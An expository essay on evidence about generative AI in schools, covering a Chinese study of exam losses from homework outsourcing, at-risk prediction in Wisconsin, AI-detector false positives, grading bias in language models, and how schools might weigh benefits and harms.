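Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied what pupils do when unsupervised, using records of 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18) in a county in central China over 30 months from September 2022. The records included scores for monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework, and the time between opening and submitting each assignment. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the pupils whether they used generative AI and when they had started. About 80 per cent said they used it.

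Pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the study used difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in a pupil's scores after she started using AI and subtracts the change over the same months among pupils who never started. Scores are scaled so that 100 is the average for pupils who were not using AI. If users fell from 100 to 80 while non-users stayed at 100, the estimated effect is (80 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −20.

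Six months or more after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18 per cent higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. But their monthly exam scores were 20 per cent lower. The drop was about 5 per cent for pupils who reported using AI for an hour a week or less, and about 30 per cent for those who reported using it for five hours or more.

Strömberg and his co-authors attribute most of the loss to homework outsourcing, where pupils have AI produce the assignment and skip the work that would have taught them something. After more than five months with AI, 81 per cent of users were finishing their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any pupil without AI. Their homework got high marks, but they did badly in exams. Users who still took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. This comparison does not prove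 that slowing down would help, because the users who spent longer may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn from a chatbot.

Outsourcing homework is harmful because the pupil loses practice. To solve ten equations herself, she has to recall a method taught days earlier, decide whether it applies, and notice when it goes wrong. Recalling something makes it easier to recall again, and psychologists have found that practising recall is among the most effective ways to study. If she copies a chatbot's answers, she does none of this, and she may also be less ready for the next topic.

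Even so, the loss is surprisingly large for the time saved. The pupils saved between 2.2 and 2.8 hours a week out of 42 to 44 hours of study, or about 5 to 6 per cent. For that to lower exam scores by 20 per cent, pupils must learn far more per hour from homework than from lessons, or they must have outsourced other work too. Strömberg and colleagues think both are likely.

Rismanchian and colleagues found separate evidence of outsourcing in a mathematics program used in American schools and colleges, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford (2026). Some of the program's practice problems were plain text that students could easily paste into a chatbot, while others relied on graphs. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems, and in supervised tests they did worse on the text problems than on the graph problems. This comparison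 doesn't rely on students' memory of when they started using AI.

The Chinese pupils also sat entrance exams, the *Zhongkao* for senior high school and the *Gaokao* for university. On average, AI users scored 7 per cent lower on each than they would have without AI. Among pupils who had used AI for two years or more, the losses were 24 per cent on the Zhongkao and 18 per cent on the Gaokao. Accounts of the study have confused the averages with the losses for these long-term users. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) gives the long-term users' losses as the overall fall.

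The researchers explain the delay by what the exams cover. A monthly exam tests what the class has just studied, so a pupil who outsources this month's homework will soon score lower, while an entrance exam covers several years of work. A ninth-grader who started using AI in January 2025 and sat the Zhongkao that June had done five of her six terms of junior high school without it. If the exam drew equally on all six terms, she would lose about a sixth as many marks as someone who had outsourced her work from the beginning. A trial that lasted a few weeks and ended with a broad exam could therefore detect almost none of the harm.

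### How far to trust the Chinese figures

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, the exam scores of pupils who took it up would have changed in the same way as those of pupils who never did. In the ten months before the users started, the two groups' scores moved together and differed by only about 0.2 per cent. The groups also had similar family backgrounds and earlier marks. This is good evidence that the users were not already falling behind.

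The study does not rule out that a pupil's results fell because of something else that happened when she started using AI. Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's work on human capital, suggests one possibility in the Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. In parts of China, many parents move away for work, and their children's results drop sharply. Some of those children may have turned to a chatbot because nobody was at home to help, and the study's estimate would then count the whole fall as an effect of AI.

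Strömberg and colleagues answer that such large falls hardly ever happened without AI, since only five pupils in all their data who were not using it dropped by more than 20 per cent over six months. Demombynes accepts that other shocks probably played a very minor part. Teachers might have changed their own tests, so the researchers also checked exams held on the same day in every school in the county, and found a fall of about 23 per cent.

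The case is weaker for the entrance exams because pupils sit them only once at each level, so there is no earlier trend to check. Nearly all the results also come from June 2025, so the pupils with two years of use are the ones who started by mid-2023. Their losses may be larger because the harm builds up or because the earliest users differed from later ones, and results from a single exam date cannot separate these explanations.

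The starting dates are another problem, because the pupils supplied them from memory. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered with each app, but nobody knows whether they did. The researchers argue that the likely errors would not matter much. If pupils had given dates that were too late, their scores would have started falling before those dates, which did not happen. Dates that were too early would make the harm seem to take longer to appear, but would not change its full size.

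This does not deal with the earliest start dates. The study includes pupils who said they had started in September or October 2022, and it estimates that the loss for such pupils was about 25 per cent by early 2023, the largest for any period. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022 and did not offer it in mainland China. Doubao, one of the pupils' favourite apps, came out in August 2023. It is hard to see what these pupils could have been using for homework in autumn 2022. The two-year figures for the entrance exams depend entirely on pupils who said they had started before Doubao came out, so errors in the early dates would affect those figures most.

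The effects are also so large that they need explaining. The 20 per cent fall in the monthly exams is 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which would take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. The two-year losses in the entrance exams are 1.3 and 1.5 SD. Demombynes calls effects of this size extraordinarily large by the standards of education research, and notes that a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria found a gain of 0.31 SD.

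The researchers explain that they divided by an unusually small standard deviation (SD) because their scores are averages over seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less than single marks, since a pupil's bad day in physics partly cancels out her good day in English. They say this cuts the SD roughly in half, so the effects would be about half as large in an ordinary single-subject comparison. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22 per cent, or 0.84 SD.

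The arithmetic is correct, but it implies an unusually low correlation between subjects. If *k* subjects all have the same spread and the average correlation between them is *r*, the SD of the average is the SD of one subject multiplied by √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*). With eight subjects, the SD halves only if *r* is about 0.14. Pupils who are good at one subject are usually good at others, and with a more typical correlation of 0.6 the SD would shrink by only a fifth. Differences in difficulty between exams may account for some of this, but the published explanation leaves the question open.

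Strömberg and colleagues also say that their results match earlier ones in percentage terms, since the Turkish pupils lost 17 per cent. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Turkish exam was hard and pupils without AI averaged only 32 out of 100, so a loss of about five marks was a large percentage. In standard deviations, the Turkish loss was only 0.19, less than a quarter of the Chinese loss in mathematics.

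The direction of the Chinese result is believable because it agrees with the Turkish trial and the American mathematics program, and because the pupils who used AI most lost the most. The size of the effect is much less certain. A study of another county, with dates taken from the apps' logs, would be a better guide than 1.4 SD. The harm may also be shrinking. Among pupils five months into using AI, the estimated loss fell from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 16 per cent in June 2025, possibly because pupils and teachers were adapting.

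### Enjoyment, motivation and well-being

Students are poor judges of how much AI is teaching them. In the Turkish trial, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the tutor version thought they had done significantly better, but they had not. At Middlebury, students made the opposite error. Those with AI scored higher but rated their knowledge no higher than the others did. A school can usefully survey its pupils about whether they like a new chatbot, but it will need a test to find out whether they are learning.

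Students often like using AI. The Harvard students felt more engaged and motivated with the AI tutor than in class, though they enjoyed the two about equally. At Middlebury, students who used AI rated their enjoyment of the work 13 per cent higher. Walker and colleagues describe several trials in Germany and the United States in which undergraduates found their work easier or more pleasant with AI but learned no more from it.

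Feedback that feels more supportive can even teach less. Walker and his co-authors describe a trial by Cao and colleagues in which a chatbot gave 199 American college students feedback on practice questions. Some students received the answer and an explanation at once, while others first got encouragement and hints. The second group felt more encouraged and more independent but scored lower on the test afterwards. This complicates the lesson of the Turkish trial, where the version that withheld answers was safer. The Turkish tutor's hints were based on what teachers knew about the problems, so the quality of the hints may matter more than whether students have to wait for the answer.

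Students can lose motivation even when someone else is using the AI. In another trial in Türkiye, Sungu and colleagues gave secondary teachers an AI tool, which the teachers mostly used to produce classroom materials that they changed very little. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI. Test scores did not change overall, but they fell among the students of teachers whose results had been below average. An earlier trial in England had found that AI saved teachers planning time without making their lesson plans noticeably worse. Someone who looked only at the teachers would probably have called both tools a success.

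There is much less evidence about well-being. Walker and colleagues found two trials of AI designed to improve it, both with university students. In one, using a well-being app for six weeks improved students' resilience and sense of connection to others, but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. In the other, 134 students either talked through their social problems with an AI companion or wrote about them in a journal every day for two weeks. Those with the companion became more confident in dealing with other people. Neither trial shows how using a chatbot for schoolwork every evening for a year would affect a child's well-being.

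Homework outsourcing may improve well-being, at least for a while. A Chinese teenager who studies for 44 hours a week and gets more than two of them back might sleep longer or see her friends. The county's records cover marks and homework times, so they cannot show whether that happened. If it did, her school would have to count it as a benefit, but it would also have to count the distress of a bad result in an exam that decides which university she can attend. A month of better sleep is easier to notice than a loss that appears two years later.

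### The evidence as a whole

The publisher of *Nature* has withdrawn the best-known attempt to average these mixed results, a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier studies) covering 51 studies of ChatGPT. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published it in May 2025 in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. According to Government Technology, it found substantial positive effects on learning. Riley says it had been viewed about 400,000 times before it was withdrawn.

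The retraction came in April 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026) quotes the reason as "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis". Williamson, an education researcher, had thought it premature to publish such a paper only two and a half years after ChatGPT came out. The retraction means that nobody should cite the paper as evidence that ChatGPT helps students, though it does not show that ChatGPT fails to help them. Some still cite it as evidence, including the Chinese study, dated June 2026, which refers to it when comparing school subjects.

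Other averages differ widely. *The impact of GenAI on learning outcomes* combined 68 studies and found a mean gain of 0.45 SD, with larger effects in short, small studies, which are the most likely to exaggerate effects. Contractor and Reyes averaged their own results with those of other randomised experiments, 13 in all, and found a mean gain of 0.18 SD. Neither figure predicts what a particular tool will do, because an average that includes both the Harvard tutor and the Turkish chatbot does not describe the effect of either. An average also mixes assisted performance with learning if some of the studies tested students while they still had AI.

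The Stanford team sorted the evidence instead of averaging it. By June 2026 they had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education, most of them not yet peer reviewed. They used a language model to pick out likely candidates, then researchers checked these by hand for evidence of cause and effect. Only 52 papers have passed, including 20 from the team's March review, and 42 of them are about tools for students.

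In those studies, AI was more likely to help learning when students used it to understand something than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. Tools made for education did not always work better than ordinary chatbots. Small design details could determine whether a tool helped. When Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a mathematics program for American middle schools, pupils improved on the practised material only if the program made them answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Overall, pupils did not improve significantly on a later test.

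Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether AI can produce lasting learning gains. The Chinese study is unusual in following pupils for more than two years, and it found a loss. The evidence from American schools is especially thin. In March the team had found no sound studies of AI's effects on American pupils, and by November they had found five. One of these, by Heldreth and colleagues, compared an AI version of a textbook with an ordinary digital one. Students who used the AI version scored higher both on the day and on a later test, but the trial included only 58 high-school students, and the later test came three to seven days after the lesson.

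## When a model is wrong or unfair about a student

A tutoring program that raises a class's average can still fail a student in that class. Programs that grade, predict or detect carry a more direct risk, because each result is a judgement about one student. In *Practical and Ethical Challenges of Large Language Models in Education*, Yan, Sha and colleagues (2023) reviewed 118 peer-reviewed papers, published from 2017 to 2022, on using language models for educational work such as marking essays and predicting who would drop out. They checked whether each paper's authors had mentioned or considered anything that might violate the principle of beneficence.

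Only seven of the 118 papers addressed the possibility that a model could be wrong or unfair about a student. One warned that an underperforming model could harm students' learning, and two warned about models that are accurate but unfair. Others proposed remedies. Most of the 118 papers focused on making a model accurate, and only nine released any figures on the groups of students in their data.

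These counts are out of date. The review's search ended in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, and 109 of the papers used BERT or related models, an older family of language models that mostly sort text into categories. None of the tools had yet been proven in regular use.

Later reviews found more concern about harm, but not always more evidence of it. *Beyond the Benefits* (Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) collected 224 papers that discussed harms of generative AI in university computing courses. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of papers mentioning harms grew faster than the number of papers on generative AI in those courses overall, but evidence of the harms increased only modestly. Concerns about cheating were often speculative, while harms to students' thinking had the most evidence. *Superficial Outputs, Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 empirical studies from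 2023 to 2025, found bias both when models evaluated students and when they personalised content. Research in some areas still rarely addresses ethics. *Mind the Ethics!* (2025) searched for work on generative AI in teaching software modelling and found that only three of 1,386 papers explicitly addressed ethics.

Yan and colleagues reduced beneficence to avoiding harm. They described it as concern about "potential harms and negative impacts", such as labelling students, misusing machine-generated content in assessments and algorithmic bias. A paper could meet this standard by discussing one possible harm, even if its tool had never helped anybody. Their description omits the Belmont Report's second rule, to maximise benefits. They looked for benefits under the heading of practical challenges, and found no evidence that the tools had improved teaching, learning or administration in real use.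 On the Belmont definition, that is a finding about beneficence, and it is more serious than the one about the seven papers.

The word's meaning has since shifted further. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026) cites the same review but describes beneficence as a model's ability to take different identities into account equitably. That is closer to justice, because a tool could treat every group of students equally without helping any of them.

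### Counting the errors in an at-risk flag

Suppose a university has 1,000 first-year students, of whom 100 will drop out if nobody helps them. Its model correctly flags 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the other 900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would drop out | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Would stay | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Of the 215 flags, 135 (63 per cent) are wrong. The model is still informative, because a flagged student has a 37 per cent chance of dropping out and an unflagged student less than 3 per cent. Most flags are wrong because students who would stay outnumber those who would drop out by nine to one, so flagging even a small share of them produces many wrong flags. At a college where 300 of 1,000 students would drop out, a model with the same two rates would produce 240 correct flags and 105 wrong ones, so only 30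 per cent would be wrong.

A vendor could truthfully say that the first model classifies 84.5 per cent of students correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 90 per cent correctly without helping any of them.

One of the 135 might be a student who missed two weeks of lectures while her father was ill and has already caught up. If an adviser phones to offer tutoring, she loses ten minutes and may even be glad of the call. If the adviser persuades her to switch to a lighter timetable, she could graduate a term late for no reason. Her lecturer might also see the flag beside her name and take her next weak essay as confirmation. She would find it hard to object because nobody has accused her of anything.

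One of the 20 students might have good marks but work night shifts and be about to run out of money. The model's data doesn't include his bank balance, so nobody calls him. Nobody would have called him without the model either, unless his lecturer used to ask how students were doing and now relies on the list. In that case, using the model has deprived him of help.

Beneficence applies to both the woman whose adviser slowed her down and the man nobody phoned, while a rule against causing harm applies mostly to her. The university's obligation to help students it knows are at risk does not obviously extend to him, because it did not know he was at risk. But it chose a model that would miss one in five at-risk students.

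### Wisconsin's early-warning system

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran a statewide model called the Dropout Early Warning System. The model used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, including test scores, family income and race, to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It then labelled the pupil's risk low, moderate or high. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 pupils with what later happened to them.

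The labels sorted pupils well. Nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low risk graduated on time, against 83 per cent of those at moderate risk. But just under 70 per cent of those labelled high risk also graduated on time. About 110 of every 1,000 pupils were labelled high risk, and roughly 35 of them failed to graduate on time, as did about 25 pupils labelled low risk. Some high-risk pupils may have graduated on time because the label brought them help, which would make the prediction useful and not wrong. The evidence on the label's effect suggests that this explains only a small share of the high-risk pupils who graduated on time.

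Perdomo and colleagues estimated that effect by comparing pupils just on either side of the cutoff between the labels. These pupils had almost identical scores, so a difference in their later graduation rates would show the label's effect. Those just on the high-risk side were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those just on the moderate side. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the label may have helped a fair amount, made no difference, or done slight harm.

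One reason may be that schools did not always act on the label. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that a prediction alone does not improve a student's results. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. After ten years, the state could not tell which responses to a high-risk label had worked.

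Former pupils objected to the label itself. "It makes the students of color feel like they're separated," one Black graduate said in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students wrote that the words "high risk" do nothing to motivate a struggling student, and that many of their peers were surprised to learn that the system existed. Pupils who never knew about their score could not have been discouraged by it, though staff who saw it might have treated them differently. The graduation figures make a large discouraging effect unlikely for pupils near the cutoff, but they provide little evidence about pupils far below it and don't measure how it feels to learn of the label later.

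### Accurate but unfair

The two students were also troubled that white pupils got the high-risk label much less often. Perdomo and colleagues found a different racial problem. The scores understated everyone's chance of graduating, especially white pupils'. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80 per cent, white pupils had scores of about 35 per cent and non-white pupils about 60 per cent. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached white pupils before non-white pupils who were just as likely to drop out.

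Both complaints can be true because graduation rates differed so much. In 2019–20, more than 94 per cent of Wisconsin's white students graduated on time, compared with 75 per cent of its Black students. An invented example has two groups of 1,000 students with roughly these rates, and a model whose flags are right 40 per cent of the time in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would not graduate | 250 | 60 |
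| Flagged | 400 | 50 |
| Flagged correctly | 160 | 20 |
| Flagged wrongly | 240 | 30 |
| Share of future graduates wrongly flagged | 32% | 3% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, so in one sense the model treats them alike. But a student in group A who is going to graduate is ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. The university could bring group A's rate of 32 per cent closer to group B's 3 per cent by flagging fewer students in group A, but it would then miss more of those who need help. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) explains that most research on fairness in education compares groups, and counts a model as fair if it performs equally well for each. The table shows that "equally well" has more than one meaning. Individual fairness instead requires that similar students get similar treatment.

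Whether group A has reason to complain depends on what happens to flagged students. If they get a good tutor, group B might complain instead, because the model fails to flag 40 of the 60 students in group B who would not graduate.

*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that even accurate dropout prediction reproduces injustice, because it continues a long, racialised history of stigmatising "the dropout". That claim is too sweeping if being flagged gets students help they want. But the Wisconsin data suggest that the state may not have needed to label individual pupils at all. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income. Of the 11 per cent of pupils whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those whom the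 school-based model ranked as most at risk. Help that raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points would have done about as much good in either group, assuming it worked equally well for both.

A state that followed the school-based model could pay for smaller classes or better buildings without labeling any child. In Wisconsin, five of more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. But a struggling student in a prosperous district would rank low, although her school would probably have more staff with time to notice her. The finding also depends on the sharp divisions by income and race between Wisconsin's districts, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that it holds in places like New York City.

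Wisconsin DPI stopped giving districts the scores on 12 October 2023. In its letter, the department called this a pause while it explored tools that would better meet the needs of staff and students, and told schools to use local data in the meantime.

### False accusations by AI detectors

When a detector marks an essay as written by AI, the college has no later result to check the flag against, as it does when a model predicts that a student will drop out. A student who wrote the essay honestly usually has no way to prove it. The consequences are also worse than those of a dropout flag, since the detector's flag is close to an accusation of cheating.

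Turnitin disclosed that its detector produced significantly more false positives in real use than in laboratory tests. The detector had processed more than 38.5 million submissions by the time of the report that Yan and colleagues cite. If nine-tenths of those submissions were honest, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean about 350,000 false positives. Vanderbilt University made a similar calculation when it switched the detector off in August 2023. Its students had submitted 75,000 papers the year before, so a 1 per cent error rate could have meant about 750 papers wrongly flagged.

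If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest work, a student who hands in 30 honest pieces during a degree has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.99³⁰). This assumes that errors fall at random, which they probably do not. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61 per cent of these essays to AI, but they made almost no such mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors relied partly on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary. When errors are concentrated in this way, fewer students are falsely accused, but some are accused repeatedly.

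All these figures are from 2023, and both the detectors and the models they try to detect have changed since. A college can measure how often its detector wrongly flags students' work by running it on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Hardly any of those essays can have been written by a chatbot, so almost every flag will be false. The college can then compare the rates of false flags for native and non-native speakers. This would test the vendor's figure on the college's own students, though it would not show how the detector handles the way students write now.

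### Bias in marks and comments

Language also affects automated marking. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) adapted Google's language model Gemma 3 using 480 essays that human examiners had scored. He then used it to mark 12,100 different essays, written for the TOEFL in 2006 and 2007, 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 languages. The model put 78 per cent of these essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the examiners did, and nearly all the rest one band away.

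Within every band, essays by speakers of European languages got higher scores than essays by speakers of East Asian languages. The gap that Gayed found looks like bias, since the examiners had put the essays in the same band, but some of it could reflect real differences in the writing. The medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5, and the public data do not include the examiners' exact scores. Examiners placed 61 per cent of the German speakers' essays in the high band and only 17 per cent of the Japanese speakers', so the German essays in the medium band may well have been nearer the top of it.

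An experiment can avoid this difficulty by changing the wording and keeping the content the same. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with 180 student answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, adding grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. Both models tested gave the altered essays lower marks, with effects from 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations, even when instructed not to penalise style. Marks in mathematics and programming hardly changed. A teacher may reasonably take marks off for grammar in an English composition, but these models did so against instructions, so a school cannot rely on an instruction to remove the bias.

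*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) examined the scoring of French essays and found no overall bias by gender or by the language people used. But unusual spelling could cause problems for the system, as it did with one essay containing a consistent misspelling that a native speaker would read easily. Comparing averages for men and women would not reveal that writer's problem.

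The usual checks can miss unfair scoring of small groups. According to *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), testers often compare the average human and machine scores for each group of candidates, but some groups are too small for the comparison to be reliable. A school with six refugee pupils who share a first language cannot learn much from six essays about whether the machine scores those pupils fairly.

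Comments on a draft can be biased without being harsh. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four language models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They submitted each essay several times, changing only a sentence about the writer, such as "The student is White" or a statement that the student had a learning disability. When that sentence described the student as belonging to certain races, having a disability or being an English learner, the models often praised the writing more, criticised its substance less and assumed the writer was less capable.

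Earlier research had found the same patterns in human teachers, especially white teachers commenting on the work of minority students. The four models, of which GPT-4o is the best known, were already old when the paper appeared, and newer ones may behave differently. The effects were weaker and less consistent when Tan and colleagues gave the models only a name that suggested the writer's race or gender. A school could avoid much of the risk by leaving such descriptions of students out of its instructions, but the model would then lack facts that could help it adapt its comments to a pupil who is still learning English.

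A pupil who gets this kind of feedback may be delighted with it. It does not insult her or lower her mark, so a reviewer who looks only for visible harm could approve the tool. But she misses the criticism that would have improved her next essay, which was the main benefit the feedback should have provided.

### Deferring to a person

Among the seven papers in Yan and colleagues' review, one by Schneider and co-authors suggested deferral, which means passing a case to a person when the model is too uncertain to decide it. A simple rule sets the threshold. Let *p* be the chance that the model is wrong about a case, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of having a person review it. The case should go to a person when

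*p* × *E* > *R*, or in other words when *p* > *R* / *E*.

Suppose a wrong mark does ten times as much harm as taking a few minutes of a teacher's time to check it. *R* / *E* is then 0.1, so the model's confidence must be at least 90 per cent for its mark to stand without review. At 95 per cent, the expected harm from an error is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, or half that of a review, so checking isn't worth the teacher's time. At 80 per cent, the expected harm is twice that of a review, so the essay goes to the teacher.

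The more harm an error would do, the more confidence a model needs before its output can go without human review. An error in a comment on a draft might be only twice as bad as the burden of a review, so the model would need just 50 per cent confidence. If a false accusation of cheating is a thousand times as bad as that burden, the detector would need 99.9 per cent confidence, and in practice a person should examine every case.

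The rule works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that the model is right in about 90 per cent of the cases where it reports 90 per cent confidence. Wisconsin's scores were badly calibrated, and by different amounts for different groups. If a grading model reports 95 per cent confidence in a set of essays but is right about only 80 per cent of them, errors are four times as common as the rule assumes, and the teacher never sees essays she should have checked. A school can test for this by sorting work that teachers have already marked by the model's reported confidence, then counting how often the model agreed with the teachers at each level. It should do the same for each group of pupils large enough to give a reliable result.

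Deferral also catches uncertain marks more readily than biased ones. A model that consistently marks down non-native phrasing may be very confident about those low marks, so the rule would not send them for human review.

A reviewer can miss errors, but the rule assumes that she corrects every error in the cases she checks. If she catches only a share *c* of them, review is worthwhile when *p* × *c* × *E* > *R*. If *E* is still ten times *R*, a teacher who catches half of the errors should review every case where the chance of error is above 20 per cent. If she almost always agrees with the model and catches only one error in ten, *p* would have to exceed 1 for review to be worthwhile, which is impossible however unreliable the model is. Her reviews would also give students a false assurance that somebody had checked.

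Even experts defer to machines in this way. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 per cent when it was wrong. Teachers marking essays might do better or worse, but a school has no reason to assume they would be unaffected.

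One defence is for the teacher to mark the essay before seeing the machine's mark. This takes longer than approving a mark at a glance, so *R* rises and the school can review fewer cases. The school can also slip in a few essays with marks it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers correct.

### Warning labels, balanced data and appeals

Another of the seven papers, by Angelone and colleagues, proposes that the program display its result with a warning that a teacher must check it before anyone can know whether it is correct. Yan and colleagues extend the idea to every automatic grade, so that students know a machine produced it. They also want students to know how the system reached its decision and what biases it may have.

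A warning label on a grade gives people a reason to check it but doesn't make it more accurate. Whether anyone checks depends on who reads the label and what they want. A student with an unexpectedly low mark will probably ask about it, but one who got warm, empty praise for a weak essay has little reason to. If the warning appears on every piece of work, teachers and students may also stop reading it.

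Developers can balance the training data to try to prevent errors before they reach a student. Suppose a developer has 1,000 marked essays, 900 by native speakers and 100 by other students. A model trained on them can do well overall while learning little about the smaller group. The developer can collect more essays from that group, use each of the 100 nine times, or drop 800 of the native speakers' essays. She then retrains the model and compares its errors for the two groups on essays not used in training. Yan and colleagues report that Sha and co-authors found that balancing made models both fairer and more accurate, so a developer does not always have to trade one for the other.

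Balancing the training data does not correct the marks in it. If past examiners marked some pupils unfairly, a model trained on a balanced set of their marks will still learn to do the same. Bias can also come from the text that a language model learned from before a developer adapted it for marking. *Artificial intelligence in education* (Akgun and Greenhow, 2021) gives an example from Google Translate, which translated a Turkish sentence that could mean either "he is a nurse" or "she is a nurse" as "she is a nurse", and the equivalent sentence about a doctor as "he is a doctor". Gayed concluded that the mix of essays he had used to adapt his model did not explain its preference for European writers, so rebalancing those 480 essays would probably not have removed it.

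The last remedy is an appeal. Yan and colleagues recommend that students who receive an automatic grade be able to consult their teacher about it. This protects a student only if she knows that a machine was involved and what it decided. Her teacher must also have the authority to change the result, and must judge the work afresh instead of asking whether the machine's answer seems reasonable. If an essay is flagged as AI-written, the teacher can ask to see notes and earlier drafts, or talk with the student about her argument. The college should have to show that she cheated, since some honest students do not keep their drafts.

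Appeals favour students who are confident enough to make them. A first-generation student who is unsure of her English may accept a false accusation that a classmate whose mother is a lawyer would fight. An at-risk flag is even harder to contest, because the student may never learn of it.

The 20 students whom the invented university's model missed have no flag to appeal against. They are among the 785 students it did not flag. If advisers phoned 50 of those 785 at random, they would expect to reach only one or two of the students the model missed. The university would probably do better to keep asking lecturers which students they are worried about, whether or not the model has flagged them.

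## How benefits and harms are weighed before a tool is used

Schools and universities usually have to decide about a tool before anyone has good evidence of what it will do to their own students. An assessment of its benefits and harms can go through six steps:

1. Name everyone the tool will affect, including people who never use it.
2. Fix the comparator, or what those people would have without the tool.
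3. Estimate how likely each benefit and harm is, how large it would be and how long it would last.
4. Work out who would get the benefits and who would bear the harms.
5. Ask whether the school could undo each harm.
6. Adopt the tool, restrict it, run a trial or reject it.

The comparator, meaning what pupils would have without the tool, is chosen early because a benefit is a difference between two outcomes. If essays improve by eight marks over a term with a feedback tool, and last year's essays improved by seven without it, the tool may have added only one mark. A school that rejects a tutoring program also needs a comparator, because its pupils will be left with the help they have now, which for some is none.

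Duration is harder to estimate than size because most trials last only a few weeks, while the Chinese study suggests that a loss can take years to show up fully in exams. Reversibility matters most when the estimates are poor. A school can cancel a subscription quickly, but a pupil who practised no algebra for a year has still lost that time. If a harm would be hard to undo, the school has a strong reason to try the tool with one class or for one term first.

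### An average gain with losers

Consider an invented school that is thinking of buying a chatbot for its 1,000 pupils. Compared with having no chatbot, pupils who use it as a tutor gain 0.2 SD in the end-of-year exam, and pupils who outsource their homework to it lose 0.4 SD. If *p* is the share of pupils who use it as a tutor, the average effect in SD is

0.2*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.6*p* − 0.4.

| Share who use it as a tutor | Pupils who gain | Pupils who lose | Average effect |
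|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 | 400 | −0.04 SD |
| Two thirds | 667 | 333 | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 200 | +0.08 SD |

The chatbot breaks even when two thirds of pupils use it as a tutor, because each loss is twice as large as each gain and two pupils who gain offset one who loses. The same software could therefore raise the average in one school and lower it in another. A pilot in which teachers closely supervise pupils might find that 80 per cent use it as a tutor, but the share could easily fall to 60 per cent when the same pupils are at home.

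The result also depends on what the tool is compared with. If the 200 pupils who would outsource their work already do so with a free chatbot, buying another tool does them no further harm, and the average effect at 80 per cent rises to 0.16 SD. But the school's recommendation might also lead pupils who had never outsourced their work to start.

### Whether the average is enough

A utilitarian, who judges a choice by the total welfare it produces, would first add up the effects. At 80 per cent, 800 pupils gain a total of 160 SD and 200 pupils lose a total of 80 SD, which favours buying the chatbot. But exam scores are only a rough measure of welfare. If the pupils who outsource are mostly close to failing, a lost mark may matter more to them than a gained mark does to a pupil near the top. If each SD lost matters more than twice as much as each SD gained, the utilitarian should reject the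 chatbot too.

Someone who gives non-maleficence priority would object that the school is harming 200 pupils to benefit 800 others. A doctor who recommends surgery usually weighs risks and benefits to the same patient, but here the risks and benefits fall to different pupils. Claude Bernard's rule against injuring one person for the benefit of others would forbid the purchase even if it harmed only one pupil.

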